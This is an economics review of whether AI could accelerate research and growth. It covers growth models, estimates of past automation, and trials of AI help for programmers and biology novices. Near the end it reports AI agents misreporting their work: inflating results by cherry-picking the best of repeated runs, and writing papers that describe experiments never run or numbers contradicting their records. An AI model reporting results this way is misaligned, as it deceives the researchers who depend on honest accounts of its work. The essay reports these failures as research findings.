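In the model by Davidson and colleagues, progress in one sector raises research input in others, so fields that are only partly automated can together set off an acceleration. This weakens the distinction between assistance and replacement. Take software and chip design, both with β = 2, and suppose each 1% advance in either field raises research input by 1.2% in that field and by 1% in the other. Neither field can accelerate alone, because 1.2 is less than β. If both advance together, research input in each rises by 2.2% for every 1% of progress, which exceeds β, so growth accelerates. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes even though AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors.

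Their other result, that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks, weakens the distinction further. Tadepalli's model shows how it can. Suppose each doubling of technology cuts the human-only share to a quarter. At σ = 1/2, this raises the human limit 16-fold, and with enough AI labour, research input rises 16-fold too. At β = 3, the same doubling makes research only eight times harder, so the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling of technology takes 20 years, the second takes 10 and the third 5, and growth explodes within 40 years even though AI never takes over the last task.

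In the constant-fraction model, by contrast, the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks at the same rate however advanced technology is, so growth is steady. An explosion requires that share to shrink faster and faster, so a real list of tasks would run out even sooner.

Very fast progress for a limited time requires much less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace research labour would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. Its main argument is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total mental work grows several hundred times faster than people's. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort would start to grow at nearly AI's pace.

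Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take much more research, according to the idea production function. At 1% a year, technology rises 2.7-fold in a century. Achieving that rise in a decade requires growth ten times as fast, and so ten times the research input at the start. At β = 3, research also becomes 20 times harder along the way, so by the end of the decade it takes about 200 times the original input. AI that did 95% of tasks could supply this, with about 360 researcher equivalents of AI for each human researcher. A century of progress in a decade is therefore possible without replacing researchers, provided that they can move to the remaining 5% of tasks.

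Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) are more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. They build three models of AI in research, simulate them with American data, and find that growth explodes only for particular and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters. In the first model, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends, which raises λ. Growth then explodes if the number of researchers keeps rising and collapses if it keeps falling. AI affects the speed of either outcome, but population growth determines which one occurs, so the outlook is poor if the world's population starts to shrink.

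In their second model, better AI makes ordinary researchers more productive, and ordinary knowledge makes AI researchers more productive. Each field has its own λ and β, and their equations imply an explosion if

λ × λ for AI research > β × β for AI research

With β = 3 for ordinary technology, the β for AI research has to be below one third if both λs are 1, and below about 0.08 if both are one half. These values are demanding, but whether they are unlikely depends on how fast AI research gets harder, which can't be determined from the model. In the third model, AI makes existing knowledge more useful for finding new ideas. Growth explodes only briefly in the simulations, when AI produces ideas faster than it can in the long run.

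All three models keep people in research. Almeida and colleagues set human-level AI aside as science fiction, but accept that growth would probably explode if machines could do all human work. They therefore disagree with Davidson and colleagues mainly about what AI will be able to do. Their premise has dated quickly, as AI companies now report that their own systems speed up their research, and economists now commonly study the full automation of AI research. The 2024 models remain useful for describing AI that assists with a slowly changing share of human tasks.

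### What can limit research without people

Experiments can hold back artificial researchers even more than tasks that only humans can do. Suppose experiments make up 5% of research tasks and their output can't rise, for example because mice take a fixed time to age, while AI does everything else without limit. At σ = 1/2, research input then reaches at most 20 times its original level. The limit would be 400 times if the remaining 5% were human tasks, because researchers from every other task could move to them.

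An economy with plenty of machines could raise this limit by building more laboratories. That helps if experiments can run side by side, but many can't, because the result of one determines what to try next. A drug project with five successive two-year experiments takes ten years, however clever the researchers are. If every result pointed to one of ten possible next experiments, a very rich laboratory could finish in two years by running every possible experiment at once, but it would have to run 11,111 experiments instead of five. With a hundred possibilities each time, it would need about 101 million.

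Better reasoning can make some experiments unnecessary, for example by finding a flaw in the design beforehand or replacing a test with a simulation. Its value therefore depends on the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts smaller speed-ups where experiments are slow or expensive, much as Benjamin Jones does.

AI research faces a similar problem, because new methods need testing on computers that could otherwise run artificial researchers. Eth and Davidson expect AI to find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as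 the answer is clear.

On the other hand, past researchers may have found many of their improvements because growing computing power let them search at new scales. With a fixed number of computers, the easy discoveries could run out sooner, which would lower r.

Training time is another possible obstacle to an explosion. If a training run takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. If they could repeat this indefinitely, all the runs together would take only three months. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models. Eth and Davidson therefore think that training time would probably only delay an explosion, though they don't rule out that it could prevent one.

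*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names data as another limit that could break the loop. Higher output can loosen some of these limits by paying for more computers and data collection, but this takes time and would work less well for anything that people or machines can't produce more of. *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the economy by the research group Epoch AI, lets users include such a fixed input, like land or natural resources. It can also represent limited energy, and it makes rapid investment more costly, because doubling a country's chip factories and data centres very quickly would cost much more than doing it gradually.

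The laws of physics may be the firmest limit. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, whose speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work, and no amount of intelligence can raise that limit. If every research project needs some input of this kind and σ is below 1, progress in that input determines long-run growth. Superintelligent AI might still find a substitute, such as a source of electricity that doesn't rely on heat. Aghion and colleagues therefore consider both the case where greater intelligence keeps improving physical work and the case where physical work reaches a fixed ceiling.

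Regulation differs from these limits because people can change it. The American drug regulator held its key advisory meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring it to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days in advance. In a field that moved ten times as fast, a 15-day wait would delay as much progress as a 150-day wait does now. Governments could shorten such periods, but they may also want to lengthen them if new technologies arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might tighten the rules when AI progress feels too fast and relax them when it feels too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID restrictions. Growth could then stay roughly constant for a while, even though r is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance.

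## Evidence from past automation and the projections based on it

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than a century, so economic history offers a partial test of the models above. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In that time people invented electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Charles Jones notes in an essay discussed by the blog Conversable Economist (2026) that many such inventions also automated some research tasks, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

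### The computing puzzle

Computing is the most puzzling case because a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet economic growth has stayed near 2% a year. This is strong evidence that growth does not speed up in proportion to the power of our machines.

The steady growth of American income is weak evidence that computers did little, because growth might have slowed without them. Research productivity was falling in almost every case that Bloom and colleagues studied. Suppose that without computers, growth would have declined steadily from 2% to 1% over the past fifty years. Then computers have made people 28% richer than they would otherwise be and doubled the present growth rate, even though the chart of American income shows only steady 2% growth. Jones considers the same possibility for AI in his "business as usual" scenario,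 where AI is the latest in a series of great ideas that each keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

A rough calculation suggests that computers contributed noticeably to economic growth. If machines that receive 3% of income become 1% better, output rises by about 0.03%. A hundred-million-fold improvement in fifty years is a continuous growth rate of about 37% a year, which would add 1.1 percentage points to annual growth if all the extra computing power were equally useful. Some of it is surely less useful, but even a third of that contribution would account for nearly a fifth of American growth.

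### How Jones and Tonetti measure automation

Machines can raise growth by getting better at the tasks they already do or by taking over new ones. Jones and Tonetti try to measure the two effects separately. They use official statistics for the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. The results below come from the March 2026 version of their paper, in which σ is 0.3.

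In their model, a firm hands a task to machines once machines become the cheaper option. At that moment people and machines cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards. If a machine improves by 4% a year at a task where people never improve, the task costs less than half as much twenty years after the switch. Productivity growth, which is the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, is therefore

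productivity growth = baseline + machine share of income × lead of machines

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus growth from other sources such as higher quality. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To calculate these two numbers, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines took over tasks, but there are no official statistics on this. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each sector, at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

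As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them. At σ = 0.3, this raises labour productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4%, a year. Labour productivity, as the model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Overall productivity grew by 1.2% a year and 35% of income went to machines, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

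This calculation depends on which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms spend at least as much labour on these tasks as on the average human task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people find hard take a lot of labour, so they are both expensive and suitable for machines. Given this assumption, 3.6 points is a minimum. Jones and Tonetti find a lead of at least 3 points in every sector:

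| Sector | Human tasks taken over each year | Lead of machines (points a year) | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Farming | 2.0% | 3.2 | 3.3% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 12.8% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.7% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 8.5 | 1.7% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | 1.8% |

People barely improved at their tasks in seventy years, which may seem odd. Jones and Tonetti reply that the statistics already exclude gains from education, and they ask how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

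### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that at least 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

The reason is the same as for the laboratory with a fixed set of AI tasks. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, they become about 14 times as good relative to people in 73 years. With no new tasks automated, the machines' existing tasks would become so cheap that almost no income would go to machines, and further improvements would hardly matter. In reality, the machine share of income rose from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023, because machines kept moving into tasks that were still expensive. In the four industries, where the freeze starts only in 1987, it removes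 between 20% of growth (computers) and 57% (motor vehicles).

This result favours the models in which AI takes on more tasks every year over those in which it only gets better at a fixed set. However, the counterfactual history comes from the same formula as those models, so it is not an independent test of them. The evidence is that machines kept their share of income as they improved. If σ is below 1, that can happen only if machines take over new tasks, but if σ were 1 or more, it could have happened without any.

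When Jones and Tonetti treat all capital as a single input, its measured productivity falls by 1% a year, although individual machines plainly got better. Spreading the same capital over more and more tasks would have this effect, so the decline fits the explanation, and this evidence doesn't depend on ChatGPT.

The size of the result is much less certain than its direction. For private business, Jones and Tonetti obtain the following under other assumptions:

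| Assumption | Baseline growth | Lead of machines (points a year) | Growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 | no figure |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. The baseline is also hard to believe at σ = 0.5, the value in most of the earlier examples. Unless something else held productivity back, people would have had to get worse at their tasks by almost 1% a year. Either bottlenecks are stronger than σ = 0.5 implies, or ChatGPT overestimated how fast machines took over tasks.

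The last row is the most damaging. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines need not have improved noticeably faster than people, and the minimum loss from freezing automation would be about 0.04 points of growth a year. The same would be true if the estimates were right but machines took over tasks that used only half as much labour as the average human task. A baseline of 1.1% isn't absurd, because it includes better products, better organisation and more skilful people.

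ChatGPT could have overestimated the pace because Jones and Tonetti told it to list only tasks that existed both at the start of the period and today, which excludes human tasks that appeared later, such as repairing computers. In the January version of their paper, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

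### Simulations of the coming decades

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3 and assume that the population grows by 1% a year. A fixed share of output pays for research, and research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automating part of production automates an equal part of research. New ideas improve machines much more than people, which leads to more automation, more output and more research.

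In the first simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

Jones and Tonetti run this simulation for each of their three long-run cases: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. People still do 19% of tasks, and if that share fell by 1.7% a year, it would take 109 years to reach 3%. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the share reaches 3% sooner, but economists could still learn little from growth figures about the last 3% of tasks until near the end of the century. After that, growth explodes in one case and falls toward 0.5% a year in another.

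In the second simulation, machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people continue to do some essential tasks. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so the economy is already too far behind to meet its dates. It is better read as an estimate that income would explode about forty years after machines in every sector began to improve as fast as computers.

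The first simulation is very sensitive to its inputs. In the case where the human share shrinks towards zero, the number Φ determines whether growth settles down or explodes, with the dividing line at 1. For the historical pattern Φ is 0.95, which implies that growth will eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth of total output

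With their figures, the formula gives (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 1. If automation is only half as fast, the formula gives 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3% a year instead of 19%, so the projected acceleration disappears.

Their revisions show the same sensitivity. In the January version, the lead of machines was at least 5 points, a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all growth, and incomes in 2060 were 19% above trend. Φ was above 1, so the historical pattern led to an explosion. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of their February talk, reports that full automation would bring infinite income in about two centuries. In the March version, Φ was below 1. Jones's slides from May show slightly higher growth for the historical pattern and considerably higher growth for the computer pattern, 13% in 2040 instead of 9.6%. Throughout these revisions, growth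 under the historical pattern accelerates very slowly.

### Criticisms of the simulations

One group of objections is that the model treats AI like any other machine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January version, Coey (2026) points out that a growth economist could have written the model ten years ago, and he suggests five changes.

First, companies will direct innovation at bottlenecks because that is most profitable, whereas in the model each new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same proportion. The historical rate of automation already includes part of this effect, since firms have always had an incentive to automate their most expensive tasks. But the incentive grows as bottlenecks take a larger share of income, and the model doesn't allow for that.

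Second, the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't show AI research speeding itself up separately from the rest of technology. Tadepalli and Davidson and colleagues have since modelled this feedback, with the mixed results described above.

Coey's third point is that AI may change the idea production function by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better projects. Φ is proportional to λ/β, so if AI lowered β from 3 to 2, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and the historical pattern would end in an explosion. A higher λ would have a similar effect, but the simulations already set λ to 1, which means they assume no duplication.

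Fourth, he proposes adding digital workers, whose number depends on investment in AI. In terms of tasks, however, a digital worker is a machine. It relieves a bottleneck only if it can do something that earlier machines could not, or do something more cheaply than they could.

Finally, the model assumes that either a person or a machine does all of a task, but people often work on a task together with AI. Splitting the task into smaller ones partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help when a machine makes a person better at a step the machine can't do, as when a clearer scan helps a surgeon cut more accurately. If AI improves people at the remaining human tasks, growth can stay higher even if those tasks never disappear. In the simulations, people improve by just 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is far easier than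 building a model that includes them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a later version, in which σ is 0.2. It forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. They disagree about when people will stop being the bottleneck, since the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters once machines do both. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work, such as running a kindergarten classroom, for decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots as capable as a typical person by about 2030, because AI systems can now learn many different tasks and the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

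The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they largely miss this change. But the forecast that people will be left with a tenth of their 2023 tasks by 2030 would require machines to take over tasks about twenty times as fast as they have since 1950. The argument also assumes that rapid progress at mental tasks will extend to physical ones, where progress has been slower. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than twenty years after a driverless race in 2005. For research, the forecast about robots matters most in fields that depend on laboratory work. Mathematics and software can progress much faster than in the simulations even if that forecast is wrong.

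Other evidence suggests that the simulations could be too fast. They depend on automation speeding up, but by ChatGPT's estimates, machines in private business took over 1.6% of the remaining human tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, 1.9% between 1975 and 2000, and 1.7% since then. Among the sectors Jones and Tonetti study, the rate clearly rose only in software. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* implies that automation is always slow in the long run, because the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. For example, if the share halved between year 10 and year 20, the next halving would take until year 40 and the one after until year 80. Each year would then bring a smaller boost from concentrating people on fewer tasks, although growth can still explode in that model if the economy keeps accumulating machines.

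### Fixed shocks and continuing progress

Other economists estimate how much AI will add to productivity over a single decade. A simple estimate multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI cut costs by 15% on 5% of all work, productivity would rise by 0.75%. Acemoglu (2024) estimates a gain of at most 0.55% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel (2024) question some of his empirical choices and estimate 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

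A calculation can also treat AI as a fixed shock even if it assumes that AI is infinitely good. Jones and Tonetti's formula for a fixed set of tasks implies that infinitely good software would raise American output by only about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1/2. AI that was infinitely good at half of all paid work would raise output by 18% if σ is 0.3.

The difference from a model of continuing progress becomes clear only after several decades. If we assume that AI adds nothing more after the first ten years in the two fixed-shock forecasts, the gains compared with the old trend are:

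| Forecast | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (upper limit) | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 7% | 7% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 3% | 13% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | 140% | no limit without permanent human tasks |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows show productivity and the others show income per person. Even so, after twenty years Aghion and Bunel's fixed shock produces a gain more than twice as large as that from the historical pattern, in which growth keeps accelerating for at least fifty years. The size of the gain in the first decade or two therefore doesn't show whether it will last.

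Acemoglu's figure excludes changes to the process of science, and most of their effect would come after its ten-year window anyway. A better method for designing drugs, for example, affects productivity only after the drugs pass trials and reach patients.

### Deep learning and the equipment used in research

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson made an earlier estimate of a lasting gain, specifically for research itself, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022; published in *Research Policy* in 2024). They argue that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, makes research depend more on equipment and less on scientists. A growing economy can add computers faster than scientists, so a permanent shift towards equipment can raise growth permanently.

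To see how this works, split the exponent λ in the idea production function into λ_K for equipment and λ_S for scientists. In the long run, equipment grows as fast as total output, which is population growth n plus the growth of technology g. Steady growth then requires λ_K(n + g) + λ_S n = βg, or

long-run g = (λ_K + λ_S) × n/(β − λ_K)

A larger λ_K raises growth by increasing the fraction's numerator and, because higher output pays for more research equipment, by reducing its denominator.

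Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponents from 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model was tested on one of two standard computer vision tasks, classifying images or finding objects in them. The researchers compared each model's improvement over earlier models with the computing power used to develop it and the quality of its team. To measure team quality, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and its journal's standing from the authors' records.

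With the two tests combined, 1% more computing power was associated with 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30%. If research teams spend efficiently, these figures imply that more than a third of their budget should go to computing. American universities spend about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that if deep learning spread throughout American research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it has on average over the past 70 years.

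This gain depends heavily on β. Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate their argument with β = 1/2 and λ_S = 0.4, which makes ideas much easier to find than the estimate of 3 for the American economy. It also matters whether computing adds to the contribution of scientists or partly replaces it. If the equipment share of research spending rises from 6% to 30%, the formula multiplies long-run growth by:

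| Effect on scientists' contribution | β = 1/2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S stays at 0.4 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| λ_S falls by as much as λ_K rises | 1.27 | 1.04 |

The upper left figure is close to their headline result. The lower right figure is a lasting gain of only 4%, too small to detect in growth statistics.

The gain lasts because the formula multiplies the contributions of equipment and scientists, which assumes that σ is 1. Equipment then keeps its share of research spending however cheap it becomes. If σ is below 1, computing's share shrinks as its price falls, as has happened in the American economy since 2000, and the boost fades unless machines take over more research tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues report that their data support a σ near 1 between computing and researchers in computer vision. That may well be right for a field where bigger computers can directly improve the results.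 It is less likely for a field such as medicine, where a larger computer doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

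## Experiments on researchers and AI agents

Growth statistics mix the effect of AI with everything else that changes productivity. A randomized trial isolates the effect of AI by choosing at random which people or projects get it. The groups with and without AI are then otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference in their results can be attributed to AI.

A trial measures the effect of one generation of AI on one kind of work. Suppose AI makes people 1.8 times as fast at tasks that take up a third of a laboratory's budget. If σ is 1/2, the formula for a laboratory with a fixed budget gives a speedup of only 19% for research as a whole.

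A single trial also can't show whether the gain will last, because one-time and lasting gains start the same way. If people with AI were always 1.5 times as fast as people without it, whichever model they used, the gain would be one-time (assuming β is above 0). A lasting gain would appear only in a series of trials, as effects that keep growing or spread to tasks earlier models couldn't help with.

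### Experienced programmers

Scientists in many fields spend much of their working day programming, and METR has run two trials of how AI affects this work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

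The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, because these developers knew their projects well and may have had little to gain from a model without that knowledge. Their mistaken belief is more worrying than the slowdown, because much of the evidence on AI in research consists of scientists' own estimates.

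METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results in the second trial are consistent with zero effect. If the two estimates are independent, chance alone would not easily produce the change from +19% to −18%, but the ten participants who came back may differ from the six who didn't.

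Another reason METR considers the new data unreliable is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI for half of their tasks, especially at $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of 20 hours each, and AI cuts one of them to two hours but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 9% of the total time, but if the developer withholds that one task, the trial finds no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

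The value of the work matters as well as the time it takes. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asks separately about speed and about value to the respondent's team. If AI makes it easy to produce unneeded charts, for example, speed rises much more than value.

### One research task with two generations of AI

As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it. A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further for a particular purpose). The Fable 5 users got as far in about 4.4 hours as the Opus 4.6 users did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

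This kind of comparison could reveal a lasting gain, but so far it is a pilot on one task with a clear numerical goal. The figure also measures the time needed to reach a given result, so if the easy improvements come first, people who are 1.8 times as fast will find less than 1.8 times as much improvement in a full eight hours.

Four such steps in a row would make people more than ten times as fast at the task. But bottlenecks elsewhere would limit how much research as a whole speeds up, so repeated trials need to cover many tasks, including ones where AI does not yet help.

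### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test because a language model can explain a procedure but can't carry it out. Trials of hands-on work are rare, and earlier ones had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random to have access to both the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

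The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The result is inconclusive, because the confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

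Results for individual parts of the work are more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group completed the step. In a statistical model that combines all five tasks, AI makes success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

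Help with one step of an experiment can be lost at the next. When assembling DNA, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they requested the right materials no more often, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

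Experienced biologists might gain more from AI because they would notice its mistakes, or less because they already know most of the information it provides. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Repeating the trial with newer models and comparing the results with the original ones could show whether AI is starting to help with the later steps.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

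A trial of professional scientists at their usual work would be better evidence than any of these. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely quoted paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to provide it. The paper reported what happened when a large company gave its materials scientists an AI tool.

The paper's results are too unreliable to use. After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns with the university and said the findings should not be relied on in academic or public discussion. Their warning also applies to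 later forecasts and reviews that use the paper's numbers.

### AI agents working without people

Tests of AI agents working alone are evidence about whether AI can replace researchers rather than assist them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that agents have already beaten experts at several AI research tasks scored by a fixed metric, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Open-ended research also requires deciding which hypotheses to test and what evidence would settle the question.

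To test this, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model has learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

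They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

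The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unused. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

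Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the failures don't seem specific to one model.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a numerical measure of success. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

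Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best. If a useless method is run ten times, the best result will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average by luck alone.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments, so having the right idea was not enough. Its failure resembles those in the other test, where agents could run experiments but misinterpreted disappointing results.

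Results are no better in the natural sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. They also listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

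### The cost of checking

In all these tests, people still had to choose the question and judge the answer. A laboratory will hand a project to AI only if using the AI and checking its work costs less than having its own researchers do the project.

Suppose a project takes a scientist 100 days, an agent costs almost nothing, and checking its paper takes a scientist three days. If 2% of the agent's papers are good, finding a good one takes 150 days of checking, so the scientist should do the project instead. At 10% it takes 30 days, so a modest rise in reliability can turn a useless agent into a valuable one. But even if every paper is good, each still takes three days to check, so the scientist's output can rise at most 33-fold. To raise that limit, AI would have to do some of the checking.

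None of the 135 attempts in *Into the Unknown* succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below about 2%, assuming the attempts were independent. The agents would not save time in this example, though they might if a project took a year or an expert could spot a bad paper in an hour.

### Newer models on the same tests

Few tests have covered several generations of models. METR (2026) proposed a measure for such tests, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the results for the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models started from a highly optimised program and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 made training about 1%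 faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People need roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. The best agent's expenditure horizon was $3,300.

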